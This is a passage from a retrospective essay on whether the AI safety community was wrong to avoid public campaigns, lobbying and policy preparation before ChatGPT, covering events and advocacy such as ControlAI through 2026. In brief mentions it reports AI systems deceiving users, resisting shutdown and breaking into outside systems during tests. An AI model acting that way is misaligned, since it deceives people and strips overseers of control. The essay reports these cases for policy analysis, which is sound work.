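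He also answered two common objections. He accepted that a lone inventor might build superhuman AI, but thought a well-funded group was more likely to do it. And he thought a little regulation would not erase American companies' large lead.

Altman thanked Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei for reading drafts. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, wrote the same year that it would be premature to advocate regulation. Karnofsky had therefore seen a list of policy proposals before it took that position, which weakens the defence that nobody could think of any. Altman admitted that the list was not nearly specific enough, and he doubted that the safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. He also wanted a rule that the first superhuman AI must never harm humanity, which nobody knew how to implement. But a legislator could have understood and enacted his proposal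 for regular demonstrations to a regulator.

Altman was less hopeful about what was possible than the post suggests. Ngo's 2026 retrospective on the field, *What just happened?*, quotes the email in which Altman proposed to Elon Musk what became OpenAI. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Ngo gives this as an example of treating an outcome as so inevitable that one feels free to hasten it.

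People also objected at the time to the community's preferred alternative, private persuasion of powerful people. After OpenAI's launch in December 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised its plan to make advanced AI widely available in *Should AI Be Open?*, on the Future of Life Institute's website. Altman had argued that many AIs would restrain a single bad one. Alexander replied that both sides were talking about who would "use" a vastly superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. The real alternative to a campaign was quiet influence, and a careful reader could see its risks by the end of 2015. Defenders of restraint often overlook those risks by comparing a campaign with doing nothing.

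Other early dissent is easy to find. The 2014 policy brief from Oxford and Cambridge had described dangerous technologies as under-regulated. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that governments should regulate AI before something went wrong. A former MIRI researcher recalls telling colleagues, from about 2017 onward, that ordinary people could easily understand the danger, and getting a poor reception on LessWrong.

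But people remember dissenters who proved right much better than those who proved wrong. Suppose that in 2016 twenty people each made a different bold prediction with a 10% chance of coming true. On average, two will be right. By 2023 those two have an audience and a reason to link to their old posts, while the other eighteen have neither. A newcomer reads the two old posts and concludes that the community ignored good advice, although nobody in 2016 could have known which two of the twenty to believe.

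The same selection happens within a single text. Altman's demand for regulation looks prescient now, but hardly anyone mentions his suggestion that the most optimistic future was some kind of human-machine merger. A fairer test of dissenters is whether their reasons were good at the time. Altman's argument that advanced AI would probably come from a well-funded group passes, because readers could compare it with the money and people DeepMind and Google were already assembling. Musk's warning to the governors is weaker evidence, because he gave officials an urgent conclusion but little they could check.

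### Too few people, and the wrong ones for politics?

Most of the 17 AI safety experts Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) did not bring up politics when asked about the community's mistakes in general. He interviewed them between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine criticised the community's reliance on theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Three said it had underestimated the potential of winning over the public and getting policy passed. Three also thought it was a mistake to advocate a pause in AI development.

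Three is a minimum. McLean did not raise every subject with every participant, so the other 14 may have agreed. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, because none of the staff he approached was available. Everyone he interviewed knew about ChatGPT. The interviews show that some informed people consider the neglect of politics a mistake, but not how many do or whether they would have said so in 2019.

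The participants' explanations are more useful than the count. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith that people can solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, thought people unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical and had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they already enjoyed. Grace noticed similar motives, including the fascination of understanding minds and the discomfort of opposing friends in AI companies. A convenient belief can be true, but people have more reason to check it, and many in the community checked their beliefs about politics much less thoroughly than their beliefs about AI.

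One reader of McLean's results defended the technical focus as correct for its time. This reader argued that the early members were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed, and might have caused more disasters like the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, which the reader blamed for the founding of OpenAI. Another participant, in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, was astonished at how well the movement had done for "a bunch of contrarian weirdos with below-average social skills."

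These self-descriptions are half-joking, but they contain a reasonable point, since mathematicians with little interest in other people's opinions make poor lobbyists. That excuses individuals more than it excuses funders, because an organisation that lacks a skill can hire people who have it, as Open Philanthropy showed in 2019 when it funded CSET.

The defenders' best argument is that there were too few staff. The former FHI employee who recalled dozens of neglected projects there gave another example, a system for testing whether public messages about extreme risks would work well and hold up under criticism. It got as far as an early plan and stopped for lack of people. Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, published in 2020. The employee thinks the book was clearly a better use of Ord's time, even in hindsight, because officials at the United Nations read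 it. More junior staff were doing research and running summer schools, and the employee would not have swapped that work for public relations either.

In the 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one participant asked who should have done something else. Rob Miles had been explaining AI safety on YouTube since 2017, Kelsey Piper had been writing about it for the news site Vox since 2018, and Matheny had gone into government and then founded CSET. The remaining candidates were mostly computer scientists with no particular talent for talking to the public. The person who started the discussion agreed that diverting them would have made no sense.

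Limited capacity largely excuses the researchers. Oxford's hiring limits meant that even a large grant did not add many staff at FHI. But the number of suitable people depended partly on earlier choices. Students who heard in 2015 that only technical work mattered were unlikely to become congressional aides by 2019. Open Philanthropy had the money to recruit different people and was not bound by Oxford's hiring rules, so it has a much weaker excuse than FHI.

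Defenders also say that strategists could not prepare for every possible future, and one participant in the discussion said the community might have prepared for the wrong one. The participant who had pointed to Miles, Piper and Matheny added that any plan would go out of date every couple of years, because nobody knew in advance which policies to ask for or which arguments to answer.

This is a good objection to writing a detailed plan for the spring of 2023, but a weaker one to preparation that would help in most futures, such as clear introductions for non-experts, contacts in several governments, or a few draft bills. Another participant passed on a superforecaster friend's criticism that the community doesn't really do scenario analysis, or working out in advance what to do in each of several futures. If that is right, people took the number of possible futures as a reason to plan less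 when it should have led them to plan more.

The last defence of restraint is that political work might have damaged the community itself. One regular on LessWrong argued that advocates are tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain power, and that young people who spend their first years persuading others learn to think badly. That risk is real and hard to measure. It applies much more to rallies and slogans than to drafting a technical standard, so it mainly supports the decision not to run a mass campaign.

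### An example with invented numbers

A more detailed version of Judge Hand's formula shows how these arguments fit together. An action taken in case AI arrives early is worthwhile if

p × g × V > C + b × H.

Here p is the chance that AI arrives early, and g is how much the action would raise the chance of a good outcome if it does. V is the value of a good outcome, C is the cost of the action, b is the chance that the action backfires, and H is the harm if it does. The formula leaves out any benefit the action might have if AI arrives late. Every number below is invented.

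Suppose that p is 0.1, g is 0.05 and V is 1,000. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. Quiet preparation costs 1 and has a 0.05 chance of doing 20 units of harm, for a total of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, so it passes. A mass campaign costs 2 and has a 0.3 chance of doing the same harm, for a total of 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8, so it fails.

Changing one input at a time shows how secure each result is:

| Input | Value for preparation | Preparation passes if it is | Value for the campaign | The campaign passes if it is |
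|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival, p | 0.1 | above 0.04 | 0.1 | above 0.16 |
| Gain in the chance of success, g | 0.05 | above 0.02 | 0.05 | above 0.08 |
| Value of success, V | 1,000 | above 400 | 1,000 | above 1,600 |
| Cost, C | 1 | below 4 | 2 | never, even at zero |
| Chance of backfiring, b | 0.05 | below 0.2 | 0.3 | below 0.15 |
| Harm if it backfires, H | 20 | below 80 | 20 | below 10 |

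Preparation still comes out as worthwhile if any single input is wrong by a large amount. Its chance of backfiring could be almost four times as high as assumed, or its benefit less than half as large. The campaign comes out as not worthwhile, but by a smaller margin, and modest changes to the inputs can reverse that result. Its financial cost hardly matters, because the risk of backfiring alone outweighs the benefit.

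The campaign's result depends a good deal on which forecast a strategist believed. Karnofsky's minimum of 10% by 2036 gives the result above. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of about 15% gives a benefit of 7.5, just short of the 8 required, and her revised estimate of 35% in August 2022 gives 17.5. A reader could have derived a forecast of about 22% from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. That gives a benefit of 11, which would already have been enough.

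Six of the eight FHI staff whose forecasts Ord collected in 2017 gave AGI at least even odds by 2035. If p is 0.5, the campaign passes unless g is below 0.016. Anyone with that forecast had to defend restraint almost entirely on political grounds, by arguing that a campaign would achieve next to nothing or do far more harm than assumed here. That was a respectable argument in 2017, because campaigners had few policy proposals ready. But people with that forecast also had an especially strong reason to write some.

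Higher stakes increase the harm from a backfire as well as the benefit of success. Some critics say that with human extinction at stake, even a small chance of success would justify a campaign. The campaign does pass if V alone is raised, but in the example H is 2% of V, so it rises too. If the stakes were ten times as high, the benefit would be 50 and the campaign's total downside would be 2 + 0.3 × 200 = 62, so it would still fail. Preparation would have a total downside of 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 11 and would still pass. Critics and defenders who agree about the stakes therefore need to argue about b and g, on which the community had collected little evidence.

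### The four choices, period by period

These verdicts apply to the better-informed organisations, especially the funders. A researcher with no budget and no political contacts deserves a milder one.

| Choice | 2014 to 2016 | 2017 to 2019 | 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mass public campaign | Sound | Defensible | A close call by late 2022 |
| No lobbying for binding law | Sound for broad laws, doubtful for small measures | Sound for broad laws, probably a mistake for monitoring | A mistake once governments were drafting laws |
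| No attempt to slow AI | Sound as policy, but too little study | Defensible as policy, but a mistake not to study it | Uncertain as policy, but a clear mistake not to study it |
| Little preparation | Too little, but largely excusable | A mistake, mainly by funders | The clearest mistake |

**The mass campaign.** In 2014 to 2016 the community had no agreed demand, few people who could run a campaign and good reasons to fear a backlash. Someone could have doubted each of these reasons for waiting and still found them persuasive together. The case for waiting weakened after 2017, because governments were taking an interest in AI anyway and publicity could do less to start a race. GPT-3 and the scaling laws weakened it further in 2020. Cotra's revision in August 2022 should have prompted a fresh decision, but ChatGPT came out less than four months later, which is hardly enough time to organise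 a mass movement. This was the closest of the four decisions, so hindsight is most likely to distort the verdict here.

**Lobbying.** A broad law written in 2016 would probably have regulated the wrong things, so MIRI's advice against one was sound. But that advice covered only broad laws, and few people followed up with narrow proposals. Altman had suggested in 2015 that companies should show regulators what their systems could do, and by February 2019 OpenAI was recommending that governments measure the progress of AI. With a leading developer in favour, asking for this carried little risk of angering the field, and organisations with policy staff had little excuse for not doing so.

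The European Commission's draft law of April 2021 removed the last argument for staying out of politics, because legislators were going to act anyway. The Future of Life Institute sent comments on the draft that year. Others that had the money to take part but no plan to do so were still following a rule against premature regulation that no longer applied.

In 2016 nobody could name a specific kind of AI research to stop, so it made sense not to demand a slowdown, but it made less sense to have so little idea of what a good one would look like. From 2018, when OpenAI published its analysis of computing power, the supply of specialised chips was an obvious place to start. A few researchers could have worked out in months which limits were enforceable, who would evade them and how long they might delay AI development.

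That study might have supported the sceptics. Shah's objections might have proved decisive, and publicly demanding a slowdown in 2021 could have been a bad idea. The community's mistake was to settle the question without studying it, like the doctor who did not open the medical journal. This is the strongest part of Grace's charge.

**Preparation.** The critics' case is strongest here because they can accept the strategists' own forecasts. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He also expected that many people would become intensely aware of the risks if it came close. Together, these beliefs imply a substantial chance that politicians would ask for advice within two decades, so it was worth having some ready, even without foreseeing ChatGPT.

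Open Philanthropy acted on it in part. CSET was a large investment in this kind of moment, and it trained people and made contacts that a campaign could not have produced quickly. The gap was in proposals and public explanation. A team of five, at roughly $200,000 each, could have drafted measures against catastrophic risk for about $1 million a year. CSET received eleven times that. The small workshop that Owen Cotton-Barratt led at Oxford in 2017 shows that the idea was already available, and the lack of a sponsor held it back more than the lack of a better forecast.

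Dan Hendrycks's experience in 2022 shows how long such work takes. He foresaw the surge of interest and changed his plans before ChatGPT. According to his account in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, he ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, but it didn't produce the writing he needed. That winter he began writing an overview of catastrophic risks himself. He had a usable draft in April 2023 but decided to restructure and lengthen it, so it was still unfinished when the leaders of AI companies were getting ready to sign his organisation's statement on extinction. He had better foresight than almost anyone and still started too late to have everything ready. It would have been sensible to begin work that takes a year or more while the need for it still looked unlikely.

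## What do events since 2023 show about the earlier choice?

Judging people on the evidence of their time means setting aside what happened later. That is the right default, but it is slightly too strict, because we can sometimes learn something about a decision from its result.

### When a result is fair evidence

*Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) argues that judging a decision by its result is not always an error. If good decisions turn out well more often than bad ones, someone who knows little else about a decision can reasonably treat its result as evidence of its quality.

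How much weight an outcome deserves in judging a decision depends on what else the judge knows. Baron and Hershey noted in their earlier paper that an outcome is evidence about the quality of a decision only when the decision-maker knew things that the judge can't see. That is why governments investigate space shuttle accidents but rarely policies that worked. Outcomes are most useful as evidence when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew.

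Later events are more useful for judging some strategists' reasoning than others'. MIRI published the reasons for its 2016 advice against broad regulation, so readers can assess most of its reasoning directly, and ChatGPT adds little evidence. Holden Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 relied on an unpublished list of research problems and on private conversations. Outsiders have few other ways to check that reasoning, so later events are more useful for judging it.

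An example with invented numbers shows how far a result should move someone. Suppose a judge has read the published record and thinks there is a 40% chance that restraint was unsound on the evidence of the time. The bad outcome is that AI becomes very powerful while the laws on it stay weak. The judge gives this a probability of 0.7 if restraint was unsound. If restraint was sound, the probability is still 0.5, because the problem is hard and even good strategies often fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that restraint was unsound, given the bad outcome, is

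(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.28 / 0.58 ≈ 48%.

The judge should move from 40% to 48%, and should still think restraint slightly more likely to have been sound than not. The size of the change depends entirely on how closely the judge thinks results follow from decisions:

| How closely results follow decisions | Bad outcome if unsound | Bad outcome if sound | Chance it was unsound, after a bad outcome | After a good outcome |
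|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Loosely | 70% | 50% | 48% | 29% |
| Closely | 90% | 30% | 67% | 9% |

Critics who treat the state of AI policy today as proof of an earlier mistake are assuming something like the bottom row, where a sound strategy gives a small community an implausibly high 70% chance of getting strong laws in time. With the middle row's numbers, the judge would need to see eight independent bad outcomes to be more than 90% confident that restraint was a mistake, and only one has occurred.

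Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's argument is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that bad decisions usually end badly, this one ended badly, and so it was a bad decision. The objection is fair against anyone who relies on that reasoning alone. It doesn't apply to the calculation above, which starts from what the judge already believed and allows for sound decisions that end badly.

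### How the verdict moved with the date

Even a judge who uses Bayes' rule correctly has to decide whether the outcome was good or bad, and the apparent answer has changed several times since ChatGPT's release. With the numbers in the example, the judge would put the chance that restraint in 2016 was unsound at 29% if things seemed to be going well and 48% if they seemed to be going badly.

In mid-2023, things seemed to be going well. The heads of the leading AI companies had just signed a statement on extinction risk, and Britain was planning an international summit. At the time, a LessWrong commenter credited the warm public reception to twenty years of groundwork.

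A year later, in a popular comment on the same forum, robo (2024, *robo's Shortform*) took the reception as evidence against the community. The "Big Stupid" of 2013 to 2023, robo wrote, was that people who wanted to stop dangerous AI had responded by researching how to build AI. In robo's view, they had thought it gauche to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. The comment was a gut reaction, robo warned, but it was mainly meant to ask for a plan for the day when 40% of people realise that AI could take over. Using the outcome this way is legitimate, because it draws a lesson for a similar decision that people still have to make.

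By the end of 2024, one could argue that advocates had done too much. Leicht (2024) suggested that they had pushed for binding rules too early in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a policy specialist's review of the two years after ChatGPT. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and the fight over it had left an organised opposition. President Biden's executive order was in danger, and the French government seemed intent on obstructing safety measures. Leicht doubted that the advocates' work had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

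Later events supported only part of Leicht's case. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That September, however, California passed a narrower law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans. Leicht had recommended building government institutes to study AI, arguing that they made few enemies. But in June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name and shifted its focus to standards and innovation.

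Advocates were also short of money and people. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that had lobbied Congress for a strict law since 2023, ran out of funds in 2025. By one estimate from that May, American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. García Martínez (2026) quotes this estimate with approval in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, though she is an advocate and has an interest in the conclusion. By mid-2026 some advocates were arguing that the field had enough ideas but lacked the political will to carry them out, since companies and governments had not adopted even well-known precautions.

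The mood shifted again that autumn. The heads of some of the biggest AI companies called for action on the dangers of AI, and President Trump vehemently opposed it (Karadeglija 2026, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*). Bills in both the United States and Britain would ban AI far more capable than people (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In November, ethanelasky (2026, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*) thought Congress might pass a bipartisan safety bill in its next session, although most of the proposals were modest. An anonymous forum user, Fresh Frier (2026, *Fresh Frier's Shortform*), gave a 70% chance that governments would act in time to avoid most short-term risks, but noted that most people in AI safety seemed gloomier.

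Some warnings that would have seemed premature in late 2024 seemed well informed by late 2026. In December 2024, Leicht listed models that could assist large cyberattacks or escape their users among the technologies that did not yet exist, and thought that warning about them too early would damage advocates' credibility. Less than two years later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

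By contrast, the community's quiet contact with AI companies came to look worse over time. In 2023 it seemed to have helped win the company heads' signatures. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, November 2026) argued that effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied much of the community's money and staff, had grown too close to those companies. Some people had counted these relationships as groundwork, but others now saw them as a conflict of interest.

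People are still having much the same argument about the present. In late November 2026 it concerned a proposal called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which says that employees who believe their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave and explain their fears to the press and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep open the option of careful companies building dangerous AI first and using their lead to make it safer. Ethereum co-founder vitalik.eth (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same plan as an openly domineering race to build AI before the bad guys do. That two people who know the history this well still disagree suggests that events since 2023 have not settled whether raising the alarm works.

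Katja Grace is one of the few people whose position has barely changed. She argued in 2022 that the community had dismissed slowing AI without studying it. In November 2026, she wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) that involving the public is "not very dangerous" and that too little regulation is a far greater risk than too much. She could be wrong, but she isn't simply reacting to the latest news.

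### ControlAI and the temptation to argue backwards

Critics of restraint can point to one campaign that worked much better than insiders expected. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching British legislators in late 2024. Its staff explained the risk of extinction in private meetings and asked each legislator to sign a short public statement.

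García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 legislators by mid-May 2025, about a third of them members of the House of Commons. By February 2026 she had given more than 140 briefings, and over 100 legislators had signed. ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Among legislators who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. Roughly three full-time staff did this work over sixteen months, a rate of about 94 signatures a year. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature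 bill, had averaged about 45 a year, even though Parliament had already accepted the need for climate laws when that campaign began.

Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. The writers also chose the eight campaigns for comparison, which asked for very different things, from a voter's pledge to public support for a bill. The speed is still impressive, since it is based on a count of named legislators that anyone can check.

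ControlAI has done well in Canada too. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) is a retrospective by the scientist who runs its campaign there. Working alone, he briefed more than 135 of the roughly 430 members of the Canadian parliament between July 2025 and November 2026, and more than 40 now publicly support the campaign.

Signatures have not yet produced a law. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government declined. A month later its members were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world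 on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Ministers also hear far more from the AI industry and its supporters than from ControlAI. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with the former between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with the latter.

ControlAI's own statement is good evidence that the same approach would not have worked in 2016, because a campaigner then could not have written the first or last of its four sentences. In the first, ControlAI says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies want the world to make extinction risk a priority. Those people called for this together in May 2023, and the two best-known laureates among them, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, won their prizes in 2024. In the last, ControlAI asks Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, which the Labour Party made in its 2024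 manifesto.

The meetings would also have been different. García Martínez tells legislators about AI systems that deceive their users or resist shutdown, although no engineer programmed them to. In 2016 that was a theoretical argument, and few legislators had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. She also says outside developments helped the campaign.

Other parts of ControlAI's experience are more relevant to 2016. When its staff first showed the statement to parliamentary aides and some legislators, they were told that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction." García Martínez almost believed it. She also expected meetings to differ greatly by party, but found that a legislator's background mattered more. These were errors about how politicians respond when somebody talks to them in person, and people could have made the same errors in 2016. The campaign therefore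 gives some reason to think that the community was too pessimistic about politicians, and a better reason to think that it could have tested this pessimism with little effort.

A much lower success rate would still have been informative. If one legislator in twenty had signed in 2016 instead of about one in two, 160 meetings would have produced eight supporters. Eight would have been far too few to pass a law, but enough to ask questions in Parliament and to show a funder whether the work was worth expanding.

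In 2017, students at Cambridge set up a cross-party parliamentary group on future generations, which covered extreme risks from technology along with other long-term problems. Dozens of legislators eventually joined. This suggests that British legislators would listen before ChatGPT, but not that they would have backed binding law. As lgonza points out about another campaign, joining such a group commits a politician to much less than signing a specific statement.

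People chose ControlAI as an example after seeing its results, as they did with the early dissenters who proved right. The Center for AI Policy took a similar message to Congress but has since closed, and groups that run out of money rarely publish a polished account of their methods.

The same care applies to the fear that a campaign would have made AI safety a partisan cause. garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that partisan support doesn't damage a popular issue. He notes that President Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. But the argument explicitly depends on how popular and prominent AI safety has become. In 2016 few voters had any opinion on it, so a party could have shaped their views from the start.

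### What earlier advocacy might have gained or spoiled

Anyone who says restraint did harm is comparing the real world with one in which the community campaigned before ChatGPT. That world could plausibly have been better or worse than ours.

Earlier political work would mainly have given the community influence over the details of rules. In November 2026, ethanelasky described draft ideas in Washington for government-licensed evaluators of AI systems. Some versions would admit only for-profit companies, and others would exclude anyone funded by people with ties to an AI company. These restrictions could exclude several of the nonprofits that now do this work. Congressional staff often write such clauses, and many of them want technical advice but don't know whom to trust. If the community had been getting to know them since 2016, more of its members might have taken part when governments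 began drafting rules in 2021 and 2023.

Early campaigners would also have faced weaker opponents. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two political groups before the 2026 American elections, to unseat politicians who did not support AI development strongly enough. No industry had that much at stake in general-purpose AI in 2016. A small measure adopted then, such as creating a public office to track AI capabilities, might have been well established before anyone had a reason to fight it.

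Leicht's essay explains how the same campaign could have gone wrong. He thinks that after ChatGPT, advocates relied heavily on the danger that AI would help people create pathogens, because it was vivid, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that the immediate risk was limited. Rules for future technology are also easy to attack, because their burdens come at once and their benefits come later, if at all. And opponents who have organised once can quickly do so again.

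All of these problems would have been worse in 2016. Campaigners would have been warning about systems that were at least six years away, and their best evidence would have been a Go program. By the time ChatGPT appeared, politicians might have remembered AI risk as an old scare. It is also possible that nobody would have paid attention, and the campaign would have wasted some money and a few careers with little other effect.

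Nobody can observe which of these would have happened. An earlier campaign would also have changed the conditions a researcher would want to hold constant, such as who trusted whom in November 2022. Comparing countries helps only a little. Leicht found the British government fairly supportive of safety work and the French government hostile, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and advocates tend to go where they expect to be welcome.

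The friendly reception in 2023 is ambiguous for the same reason. Restraint deserves some of the credit if politicians listened because the people warning them were researchers with no history of campaigning, but none if ChatGPT would have made them listen to anyone. The events fit both explanations, so the two inputs that mattered most in the earlier cost-benefit example, the gain from a campaign and its chance of backfiring, remain guesses.

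### When nothing terrible has happened yet

Defenders of restraint can misuse outcomes too. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale the community feared, but this does not show that people who wanted to campaign in 2016 were alarmists.

The absence of a catastrophe by 2026 is very weak evidence, because one was unlikely by then under any strategy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe by 2026 was 2% if restraint was unsound and 1% if it was sound. A judge who began with a 40% chance that it was unsound should now think

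(0.4 × 0.98) / (0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 39.8%.

Nearly all of the original doubt remains, as it would for the city of Duluth in the drawbridge experiment after a few dry winters. If the true chance of a flood is 20% a year, the city will get through three winters without one about half the time, whether or not it should have hired the operator.

The period in which restraint could matter is also far from over. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks, mainly in software, that models complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours. vitalik.eth remarks that people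 were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and that two years later AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis. The laws and relationships that the community did or did not build before 2023 will be tested hardest by systems that nobody has released yet.
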